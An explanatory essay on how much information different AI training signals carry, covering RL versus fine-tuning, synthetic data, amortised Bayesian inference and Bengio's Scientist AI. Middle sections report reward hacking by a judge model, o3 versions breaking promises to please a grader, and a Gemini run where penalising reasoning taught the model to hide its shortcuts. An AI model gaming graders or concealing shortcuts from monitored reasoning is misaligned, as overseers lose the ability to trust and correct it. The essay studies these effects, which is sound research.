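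In the experiments, reinforcement learning with this adapter worked as well as training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, small adapters fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. These results fit the estimate but don't show that the number of bits caused them. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the limit may apply only to methods that learn from the reward alone. A method that also learned to predict what the model observes during each attempt could get much more information from it.

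### Is reinforcement learning short of information?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning provides especially little information when a model is still bad at a task. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token, and the model gives that token probability $p$. Showing the model the right token supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, while telling it whether its own guess is right supplies $h(p)$ bits on average, where $h$ is the binary entropy function.

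| Chance that the model is right | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The verdict supplies more information once the model is right more than half the time. But if, as Patel assumes, every tenfold improvement in a model's success rate takes roughly the same amount of computation, this is only a small part of training. Going from 0.001% to 1% takes three tenfold improvements, while going from 50% to 100% takes less than a third of the computation needed for one.

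Toby Ord, a philosopher, takes the length of answers into account in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that next-word training supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its course. A model that reasons for more than 10,000 tokens before answering gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens from a verdict on its answer. Ord guesses that a single attempt at a long software task might take a million tokens, and the model would still get only one bit from it.

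Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits and that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether a model succeeds at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters. In his view, reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. He expects models trained this way to show fewer unexpected abilities in areas developers did not target.

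The AI researcher Beren Millidge once agreed with Ord's reasoning but found it hard to reconcile with results. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is practically impossible with next-word training. In a July 2026 reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides are enough because they all concern the goal. Next-word training provides far more bits, but most are about predicting particular words, which is noise for someone who only wants the model to solve the problem.

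Millidge still accepts much of the original argument. A verdict can change a model only slightly, so reinforcement learning works when the model is already close to the desired behaviour and could not teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore first train models on text that resembles the target tasks, which raises the success rate enough for verdicts to provide useful information. Millidge also assumes, in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the developers want.

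Part of Millidge's evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though the fine-tuning trains on every token. Chaudhry found the same in a counting experiment. But only the selection of those answers adds information, so a careful count of bits gives no reason to expect this kind of fine-tuning to work better.

The argument about noise is stronger. Features of an answer that are unrelated to its correctness, such as the choice between two synonyms, push the weights in random directions. If training keeps only the correct answers, the variance of these pushes is proportional to the success rate $p$. If it subtracts the average reward, as reinforcement learning usually does, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, while the average useful push stays the same. Subtracting the average cuts the noise variance tenfold at a success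 rate of 90%, but makes little difference at 10%.

### Thirteen trained numbers

If a model needs to store very little to learn from verdicts, a tiny update should be enough for reinforcement learning but not for supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. The method multiplies a few trained numbers by fixed random matrices and uses the result to adjust weights throughout the network.

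| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, produce 90,000 verdicts. The useful result of those verdicts therefore fit in 208 bits, at least for a model that already had most of the ability it needed.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how each kind of training separates useful features from useless ones. When a model attempts the same problem several times, the features that lead to success correlate with the reward, and the others cancel out. A worked solution in a fine-tuning set comes with no reward to show which features matter, so the model has to treat the method and the wording as equally important, which takes more capacity.

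The size of the improvement is uncertain. Morris and colleagues compare these scores with a starting accuracy of 76%, but they also list 88.2% for the same model, taken from another study. If the second figure is right, training 13 numbers raised accuracy by about three points, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The gap between the two methods is the same with either starting figure, but it may depend on the solutions used for fine-tuning, since the model had to imitate answers it had not written, and their style may have suited it badly.

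Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems before, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well. The experiments covered only mathematics.

### Measuring what an adapter stores

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage directly. They first trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence takes 704 bits to record, and no knowledge of language can shorten it, so any saving must come from memory. If the trained model can encode a sequence in $\ell(x)$ bits, the adapter has memorised

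$$m(x) = \max(0,\;704-\ell(x))$$

On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for training all the weights. At equal size, adapters on the layers that process each position separately stored 50% more than adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across positions.

These measurements support Thinking Machines Lab's assumption that its adapters had spare capacity. They also change the result of one of Ord's checks, which divides GPT-4's size by its training tokens and gets about 3 bits of storage per token. That figure assumes roughly 30 bits for each of a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the same calculation gives 0.4 bits per token. The model would then retain much less than next-word training supplies, but still thousands of times more per token than a verdict after 10,000 tokens supplies.

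Tan and colleagues then compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. They trained the same kind of adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 94% with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. To separate memory of the examples from skill at addition, they calculated

$$G = \sum_{\text{training}} w(x,y) \;-\; \sum_{\text{held out}} w(x,y)$$

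where $w(x,y)$ is the number of bits by which training shortens the code for answer $y$, and the two sums cover 2,000 additions each. Learning to add shortens both kinds of answer, so it mostly cancels out. The researchers also trained control adapters on a different set of additions, to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two halves.

After this correction, fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and GRPO about 57. Both figures are tiny for 2,000 examples, and the controls varied by 15 to 36 bits between runs, so the ratio is only roughly three to one. Tan and colleagues also used each method's standard learning rate, which was ten times lower for GRPO.

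The difference was much clearer for planted secrets. Some training questions asked for a made-up user's code, which the model could not have known. The two-digit codes carried 6.6 bits each, and fine-tuning stored 92% of them. The eight-digit codes carried 26.4 bits each. Fine-tuning stored 4.5 of those bits when a code appeared once in the training set and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. GRPO stored neither kind. The model trained with it never produced a correct eight-digit code, and even for the two-digit codes that appeared most often, at most 10 of 1,536 attempts were right.

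GRPO did store something about the additions because the model usually produced the right sum itself. Training makes the whole of a rewarded attempt more probable, including the answer. The one-bit limit therefore applies to the information in the reward, and a model can still memorise text that it already tends to write. The failure to store secrets helps a developer who wants to keep customers' records out of a model, but it makes GRPO useless for teaching the model those records.

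### Relevant bits and choices among good answers

Li and colleagues propose a way to separate the information a task needs from the rest. For a question $Q$, let $Y$ be the model's answer and $S$ the signal used for training. Sort all possible answers into classes that the task treats as equivalent, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and let $[Y]$ be the class that the answer belongs to. Then

$$I(Y;S\mid Q) = I([Y];S\mid Q) + I(Y;S\mid [Y],Q)$$

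The first term on the right is the relevant information, meaning information about the answer's class. The second term is information that only distinguishes answers within a class. The equation follows from the rule Li and colleagues used to prove the data processing inequality, because the answer determines its class. They call the relevant share of the total the signal's efficiency. A verdict that depends only on the class has an efficiency of 100%.

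Suppose a question has 1,024 acceptable answers, and a model gives one of them half the time, each equally often. A verdict on whether the model's answer is acceptable supplies 1 bit, all of it relevant. Li and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as another yes-or-no signal, which indicates whether the model's answer matches one particular reference answer. The chance of a match is 1 in 2,048, so this signal supplies only 0.006 bits, less than a tenth of which is relevant.

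But fine-tuning doesn't wait for the model to guess the reference answer. It shows the model the whole answer. If $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability for the reference answer and $p$ is its chance of giving any acceptable one, its surprise splits as follows:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p} + \log_2\frac{p}{\pi(y)}$$

In the example, fine-tuning supplies 11 bits. One moves the model towards acceptable answers, which is as much relevant information as the verdict supplies. The task does not need the other 10, which specify one answer out of the 1,024.

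The comparison favours fine-tuning when the model is weak. If only one answer in 1,024 is acceptable, the reference answer supplies 10 relevant bits and 10 bits of choice. A verdict supplies an average of 0.011 relevant bits, about 1/900 as many. Li and colleagues' measure gives the share of information that is relevant, which matters when a learner has little capacity, as in the experiment with 13 numbers. It does not measure how quickly a model learns. The planted secrets are an extreme case because each has only one acceptable answer, so every bit of the reference answer is relevant and the verdict is almost always "wrong".

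Bits of choice are sometimes useful. A reference solution may be clearer than the other correct ones, and a verdict on the final result doesn't reflect that. If one person wrote all the reference answers, many of the choices also follow a consistent style, which the model can learn once and apply everywhere.

Li and colleagues cite a judge model as evidence that broad signals generalise. The model was trained only on whether maths answers were right or wrong, but it also became better at judging code, logic and general reasoning, and it beat judges trained with rewards designed for particular subjects. In another project, a reward for shorter maths solutions also shortened the model's reasoning in other subjects. Both examples fit the theory, but neither compares signals that differ only in how broad they are.

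Li and colleagues also use the theory to explain why varied data can be more useful than a large amount of similar data. If a verdict depends only on the question and the answer, a learner that remembers everything it sees gains no information from seeing the verdict on the same pair again. Real networks learn in small steps, though, and Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned adapters needed several repetitions to store an eight-digit code.

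### When the wrong bits are easier to learn

A model can earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Li and colleagues ran into a clear case while training a judge to recognise correct solutions in maths, code and logic. By accident, all the correct solutions in the training set came from Google's Gemini, which writes at length, and all the wrong ones came from Xiaomi's MiMo, which is terser.

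The judge learned to tell the two styles apart. Its training reward kept rising, but its accuracy stopped improving on a separate test set where length and style did not reveal the answer. Its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. When Li and colleagues changed the data so that length and style no longer correlated with correctness, accuracy began to rise again. They report no figures.

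Li and colleagues argue that this happens because learners prefer whichever part of a signal is most efficient, though they acknowledge that their equation does not imply this. In this dataset, length and correctness both predicted the label perfectly, so each carried the same 1 bit, but counting words is much easier than checking a proof. Length therefore carried more usable information for the judge at the start of training. Once the judge could predict the label well from length, it had little reward left to gain from learning mathematics.

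A model's conduct can be ambiguous in a similar way. When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on generated documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise.

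The models were versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's belief about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 later.

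Højmark and colleagues also taught the models opposite beliefs about trivial matters, such as which quotation marks the grader prefers. As training went on, the models sided with the grader more often on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, the results changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

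These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures are not evidence of how the released model would behave. They do show that rewarding a model for capable work can also teach it to follow its grader, even if nobody intends this. That strategy works on almost any graded task, which may be why training favours it.

Penalties can go wrong in the same way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and concern a small run that did not produce a released model.

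Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

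The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. The penalty depended partly on the text, so it provided information about shortcuts only while the model mentioned them. As the mentions became rarer, the reasoning also became less useful for detecting shortcuts. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why.

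### Judging a sample by its effect

Developers often judge generated data by how closely it resembles real data. But a text can look right and still teach the wrong thing, as Li and colleagues' training set did. A more direct test is to estimate how training on a sample would change the model's performance on the task. After one small gradient step of size $\eta$ on a sample $z$, the loss on a test example $z'$ changes by approximately

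$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)$$

Training on the sample reduces the test loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. Researchers call this estimated effect the sample's influence.

In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a version of influence adapted to Adam, the usual method for training language models. Adam adjusts each step using a record of earlier gradients, so their formula compares the test gradient with the step Adam would take. They compared several generated datasets with real ones. Similarity in meaning, measured with a language model's numerical representations of the texts, often failed to predict which dataset would help. Average influence had a strong positive correlation with accuracy after training.

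They then used influence as a reward. One model reads a document and writes instructions for turning it into a question and answer. A second model follows the instructions, and the first receives

$$R = V\cdot\mathrm{Inf} - \lambda(1-V)$$

where $V$ is 1 if the result passes basic checks and 0 otherwise, $\mathrm{Inf}$ is its influence on a set of test questions, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for failing the checks. The first model gradually learns to ask for examples that help the learner.

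Using this data, Fan and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of hard history questions from 22.8% to 57.0%, compared with 52.8% for the best other dataset they tried. Their data gave the best result of any fine-tuning dataset on four of 12 tests in the humanities and medicine, and tied for best on a fifth. The comparison somewhat favors their method because, for medicine, they calculated influence on the official test questions of MedQA, a medical exam that was also one of the 12 tests. Even with that advantage, their data only tied with another dataset on MedQA.

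How little a text's appearance says about its effect is clearest in an experiment by Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They had a language model paraphrase Wikipedia articles and trained GPT-2 on the results. For each paraphrase $x_i$, they imagined a weight $w_i$ on its training loss, normally set to 1, and calculated how a small change in the weight would affect a target $\Phi$ measured after training:

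$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\,\Phi(\text{model trained on } D \text{ with weights } w)}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

The paraphrasing model's reward was $r_i$. One target was a QR code, a square pattern of black and white cells, in GPT-2's weights. Training GPT-2 on the paraphrases changed a 21 by 21 block of its weights so that the signs of the changes formed the code. The paraphrases thus encoded 441 chosen bits in GPT-2, although the paraphrasing model's instructions never mentioned a code.

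Thrush and colleagues also found that the method worked when they accounted for Adam's steps but failed when they calculated influence for plain gradient descent. Simple estimates of influence may therefore miss effects that appear in real training. The full calculation takes a lot of compute, and the experiments with GPT-2 used a very small model by current standards.

Influence is also only as good a training signal as the target used to measure it. If Fan and colleagues' test questions had favoured long answers, their method would have learned to produce data that made the model write long answers.

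### Breaking accidental links

The remedy in Li and colleagues' case was to separate length and style from correctness. The mutual information between length and correctness measures how much of the link remains. Suppose half the solutions are correct and half are long. If length matches correctness every time, it gives 1 bit of information about the label. If it matches 90% of the time, it gives 0.53 bits, and a judge that only counts words scores 90%. Length gives no information only when half of the correct solutions and half of the wrong ones are long.

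Developers who generate their own data can arrange this by asking every model for both correct and incorrect solutions at various lengths. With existing data, they can change how much each example counts. If 90 of 100 correct solutions are long and 90 of 100 wrong ones are short, giving the rarer combinations nine times the weight removes the link between length and correctness. But training then depends heavily on 20 examples, and reweighting fails if a combination is missing. Li and colleagues' original set had no correct solutions from MiMo and no wrong ones from Gemini, so no weighting could have separated correctness from the source model.

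A developer also has to know which link to break, and a model's attitude to its grader is harder to measure than length. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores just as well on the new tasks. To penalise reward-seeking, training would need cases that reward the behaviour the developers want when the model expects the grader to reward something else. Even then, the model might only learn to predict the grader more accurately and keep seeking reward.

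## Which generated data suits predicting, inferring and acting

Generated data can suit one training objective and be misleading for another, even when it contains no mistakes. Suppose a chess engine plays a million games against itself, and developers use the records to train three models: one to predict human players' moves, one to estimate who is winning, and one to choose strong moves.

The engine's games are poor training data for the model that predicts people. Suppose that in a certain position, club players capture a pawn 70% of the time, make a quiet rook move 10% of the time, and play something else 20% of the time. The capture loses to a deep trick, so the engine makes the rook move 97% of the time, captures 1% of the time, and plays something else 2% of the time. A model that copies the engine exactly would have an average surprise of 5.8 bits at the club players' choices. Treating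 the three options as equally likely would give 1.6 bits, and the best possible predictor would have 1.2. Training on more engine games would only bring the model closer to the engine's play, not the club players'.

The model that estimates who is winning learns from the result of each game. The engine's strength helps here, because human players often fail to win from winning positions, which makes their results a noisier guide to what good play would achieve. But a strong engine almost never gives away its queen for nothing, so the model sees few such positions and may misjudge them, although any beginner could tell who is ahead. Beginners' games are better data for predicting which of two beginners will win.

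Copying the engine's moves also works well for the model that has to play, as long as it stays in familiar positions. But the records contain only what followed the engine's moves, and a poor move may take the model to a position that appears in none of the million games. The model then also needs the rules, to play on from there and learn what happens, as AlphaZero did.

The three models have to learn different things from the same games: what people choose, how a game ends under good play, and what a move leads to. In *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) describe generating data as choosing a distribution to sample from and a way to use the samples, both to suit the later goal. For example, suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients had a rare drug reaction. Generating 490 more records of patients with the reaction may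 help a classifier recognise it, but would raise the rate of reactions in the dataset from 1% to 34%. Generating 99,000 records in the original proportions would keep the rate at about 1%, but the usual standard error would be ten times too small, because nobody has observed any more patients.

### Learning to infer from invented cases

Inference often means working back from observations to their causes, which is usually harder than working forwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. Estimating how likely rain is to wet the grass is easy, but the probability that it has rained, given wet grass, depends on every other possible cause, such as snow or a sprinkler. A simulator makes the problem easier because it generates the weather first and the grass second, so it can supply any number of examples in which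 the true cause of the grass's condition is known. A network can then learn from these examples to guess the cause from the grass.

The wake–sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published in 1995, uses this idea. It trains a generative network, which turns causes into observations, together with a recognition network, which turns observations into probable causes. Training alternates between two phases:

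1. In the wake phase, the recognition network proposes causes for a real observation. Training adjusts the generative network to make that observation more probable given those causes.
2. In the sleep phase, the generative network draws causes at random and produces an invented observation from them. Training adjusts the recognition network to make the true causes, which are on record, more probable.

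Real data therefore train the generative network, which models the world, and generated data train the recognition network, which interprets observations. The sleep phase works well only if the generative network produces realistic observations. Early in training, they look nothing like real ones, so the recognition network trains on inputs it will never receive in use.

Researchers call this approach amortised inference, because the network does the expensive work once, during training, and afterwards answers each question almost at once. If developers already have a simulator they trust, they can leave out the wake phase. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained networks entirely on invented problems in this way. The developer writes a program that draws random tasks, such as curves of various shapes. This program is the prior, since it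 expresses which tasks the developer expects before seeing any data. Each training step draws a task $t$, produces a set of examples $C$ from it, and adds one more input $x$ whose output $y$ stays hidden. The network $q_\theta$ predicts the output, and training minimises its average surprise:

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/q_\theta(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

The ideal answer is the Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the examples:

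$$p(y\mid x,C) = \int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid C)\,dt$$

This integral is usually too hard to calculate, but the network does not need it. Among all the invented problems with the same $x$ and $C$, the outputs follow $p(y\mid x,C)$ automatically. The loss is therefore a cross-entropy, and it splits in the usual way:

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p(\cdot\mid x,C))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,C)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)\big)\big]$$

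The first term doesn't depend on the network. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if the network gives the Bayesian prediction. So the Bayesian prediction minimises the loss, and a flexible enough network gets closer to it as training reduces the loss.

Müller and colleagues checked this on random smooth curves whose exact answer is known. The network's predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. No exact formula existed when the smoothness of the curves was also uncertain, but the network came closer to the ideal than two standard methods did. It was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

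### Seven heads in ten flips

Suppose a program draws coins whose probability of heads, $b$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It flips each coin ten times and then once more, and a network has to predict the last flip from the first ten. With such coins, every number of heads from zero to ten is equally common, so out of 1.1 million coins, about 100,000 give seven heads. The share of those that land heads on the next flip is

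$$\frac{\int_0^1 b^8(1-b)^3\,db}{\int_0^1 b^7(1-b)^3\,db} = \frac{8}{12}$$

The network therefore minimises its surprise by answering 8/12, or about 67%, even though nobody has taught it Bayes' rule. This is between the 70% in the record and the 50% it would give before any flips.

The answer is right only for coins like the simulated ones. For coins from a mint, which land heads between 45% and 55% of the time, the right answer after seven heads in ten is about 51%, so the network's answer is 16 percentage points too high. More flips correct the mistake. After 520 heads in 1,000, the formula gives 521/1,002, or 52%, because the simulation included coins like this one and 1,000 flips are enough to distinguish them from the others.

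If a simulation leaves out the true case, evidence cannot correct the omission. Suppose the program draws only from the bag described at the start, which holds fair coins and coins that land heads 90% of the time, but the real coin lands heads 70% of the time. After seven heads in ten, the Bayesian prediction under those assumptions is 63%. After 70 heads in 100, it moves further from the truth, to 50%, because that record is more than 1,000 times as probable with a fair coin as with a loaded one. A real network might answer almost anything after 70 heads in 100, because its training data would contain very few such records. Only about one simulated fair coin in 43,000 lands heads exactly 70 times in 100.

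Networks can come close to the Bayesian answer for the simulations they train on. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with an exact Bayesian method on problems where the exact method itself made noticeable errors, and the difference between the two was small compared with those errors. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) found that the uncertainty of small transformers was within a fraction of a bit of the exact value. The error grew gradually when test sequences were longer than those in training. For familiar kinds of input, the simulator's assumptions are therefore probably a greater risk than the network's approximation error.

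### Tables that nobody recorded

TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this method to tables, such as a list of patients with one column to predict. Its training tables come from random causal models, in which some columns influence others, and from random neural networks. A user gives the network a real table with known answers, plus the rows to predict, and the network predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. The user's table supplies all the facts about the patients, and the network weighs them according to the developers' assumptions about how tables arise.

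These assumptions have proved useful. TabPFN-3, which Schölkopf, Gambhir and colleagues (2026) trained only on synthetic data, handles tables with a million training rows. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* report, a single pass through the network beat every other model on the standard TabArena benchmark, including combinations of models tuned to each dataset.

Much of the work on successors has tried to make the invented tables more realistic. Later versions of TabPFN trained on tables with missing values, useless columns and outliers, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a variant whose causal relationships drift over time. Another project added the sharp boundaries that decision trees produce. It is hard to tell how much these changes helped because, as *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out, the second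 version of TabPFN changed the network as well as the tables.

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents a set of similar models, states that such a model succeeds on a real table only if that table resembles the invented ones used in training. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), lenders cannot assume this resemblance. Losses on loans that go bad tend to cluster around two separate values, and a network whose training tables lacked this pattern could be inaccurate and overconfident. Training on real tables may help fill such gaps. *TabICLv2* cites one project that got competitive results by training on real tables and another that improved the second version of TabPFN by training it further on them.

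### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues want to build a much more general system along similar lines. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals of its own. They would use it for research and as a guardrail that would estimate the harm an AI agent's proposed action might do and block the action if the risk was too high.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The weight of a theory depends on its length in bits, $L$, and on how well it accounts for the data:

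$$P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; 2^{-L}\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{theory})$$

A theory ten bits longer than its rival has to make the data 1,024 times as probable to get equal weight. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions by weight. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that an action will cause harm while the other gives 1%, the average should be 45.5%. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, since both fit the data. If it settles on the second, the model might predict that the action is safe.

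The world model and the inference machine need different data. The world model has to learn from observations, because no simulation can show which theory is true. The inference machine could in principle learn from the world model's simulations alone, though Bengio and colleagues would allow real data there too. They compare this to Go, where, as in chess, a page of rules can generate any number of games to train a large network. Bengio and Hu add in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that a very large inference network need not overfit, since only computing power limits the supply of "fake" examples.

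The comparison with Go is favourable to this approach, because the rules of Go are known exactly and nobody has exact rules for human behaviour. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has been less successful when the world model must be learned, and that the methods they favour have so far handled only short theories in narrow fields. By the data processing inequality, an inference machine that trains only on simulations also cannot contain more information about the world than the world model does. More computation brings its answers closer to those that follow from the world model, whether or not that model is right.

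The world model also depends partly on the inference machine. To weigh a theory, the system needs to know how probable the data are under that theory. This is often too hard to calculate exactly, so the plan is to have the inference machine estimate it. Errors in the inference machine can then change which theories the world model favours. Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in this, since it would favour theories that give usable answers, such as chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. Training can also miss a good theory because the system never tries it. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting with all the theories that human scientists have proposed, so that the system would at least not miss a known one.

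### What people say and what is true

Most available observations are texts, and people write many false things. Next-word training makes every sentence in the data more probable, so if enough web pages state that the Earth is flat, a model learns to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI would train on the same pages, but developers would tag nearly all text as something a certain person said at a certain time. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, points out that "the Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Developers would use a second tag, for facts, only for statements such as proven theorems, program outputs and scientific measurements.

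When the model explains why someone made a claim, it also has to give a probability that the claim is true. Suppose the posts on a flat-Earth forum are equally probable whether the Earth is flat or round. Then, by Bayes' rule, even a million of them don't change the probability that it is flat. They only provide information about the people who write them. The model is trained on the same text as in next-word training, but it uses the text as evidence instead of imitating it.

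Users would put their questions in the form reserved for facts. The model should then answer with its own estimate of what is true, whereas an ordinary language model gives what a person might write. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that a system trained this way would be honest by design, because the Bayesian predictor minimises its training objective. He also said the same mathematics could give similar guarantees for an agent built from the predictor.

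### The conditions for honesty

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes a model that sorts statements into true, false and unknown, and trains only on statements whose truth is certain. Bengio argues that with enough data and computation, people can trust a confident "true" or "false". This guarantee doesn't cover "unknown", which the model may answer even when it could have worked out the truth. That is acceptable in a guardrail, which can block any action it cannot confidently call safe.

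A claim that an action will cause harm is not yet true or false, so a user has to ask instead whether the probability of harm, given the data, is between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, although finding it may take a lot of computation.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and computation. Bengio accepts that a real network will always make some mistakes, and proposes that it also estimate how reliable each answer is and decline questions it can't answer reliably. Those estimates also come from a network, so they can fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the answers. Even a perfect Bayesian predictor's answers reflect only what the evidence supports, so misleading evidence leads to misleading answers.

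The tags must also be correct. An audience member at the talk objected that an attacker could plant false statements among the facts. Bengio replied that the standard for what counts as a fact should be very strict. That strictness reduces the danger, but it leaves few tagged facts in areas such as psychology and history, where the model has to rely most on generalising from other subjects. When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio raised the related problem that words used in the factual form might drift from their ordinary meaning. Bengio has arguments that this should not happen but could not rule it out, and suggested comparing the model's use of words with that of ordinary language models.

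Training must also ignore the effects of the model's own predictions. A forecast of a bank run can start one, so a model that improved its score by making its forecasts come true could learn to influence events. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore ask the model how probable an event is if the model gives a particular answer, and vary that answer. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make sure these replies are accurate.

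Bengio argues that a predictor is unlikely to acquire goals by accident, because goal-directed predictors make up a tiny share of all possible ones. In Go, if only one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, a random player has a $10^{-200}$ chance of playing well throughout. But training finds strong Go players even though they are just as rare by this count, because it does not choose at random. So the argument works only if nothing in the training favours pursuing goals, which is why the other conditions matter so much.

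A predictor without goals can still become part of an agent if someone keeps asking it which action would best achieve a goal. If that agent searches widely enough, it may find a dangerous action that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio also raises this problem, and again relies on the predictor's estimates of its own reliability. Fornasiere and colleagues say the project is under way, with tests of each part at increasing scale, so the case for it still rests mainly on theory.

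### Training agents in a simulated world

An agent needs experience to learn what its actions lead to, and collecting it can be slow or expensive. A world model can supply some of that experience. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as world models in several text environments, including household tasks, science experiments and an online shop. They had GPT-4o act in these environments, recorded 40,000 to 70,000 trajectories in each, and fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict the environment's response to each action.

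Seven agents acted in the world model, and their actions were then replayed in the original environment to test whether plans made in the world model would work outside it. The last column of the table gives the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' usual success rate in the original environment, so 1 means the two rates were equal.

| Environment | Replies predicted exactly | Success of replayed plans, relative to normal |
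|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

If errors were independent, a world model that is right 79% of the time would get ten out of ten replies right only 9% of the time. The plans did much better because many errors don't affect the outcome. In the shop, the main difficulty was the search results, which depend on what the shop sells, and extra computation could not have supplied that information. For GPT-4o the ratio was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when the simulation started from real search results.

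They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 successful trajectories, either from the original environment or from the world model. On the science tasks, the two sets worked equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. In the shop, the generated trajectories were also competitive. The world model had learned from tens of thousands of trajectories in the original environments, so it saves effort only if developers use it many times.

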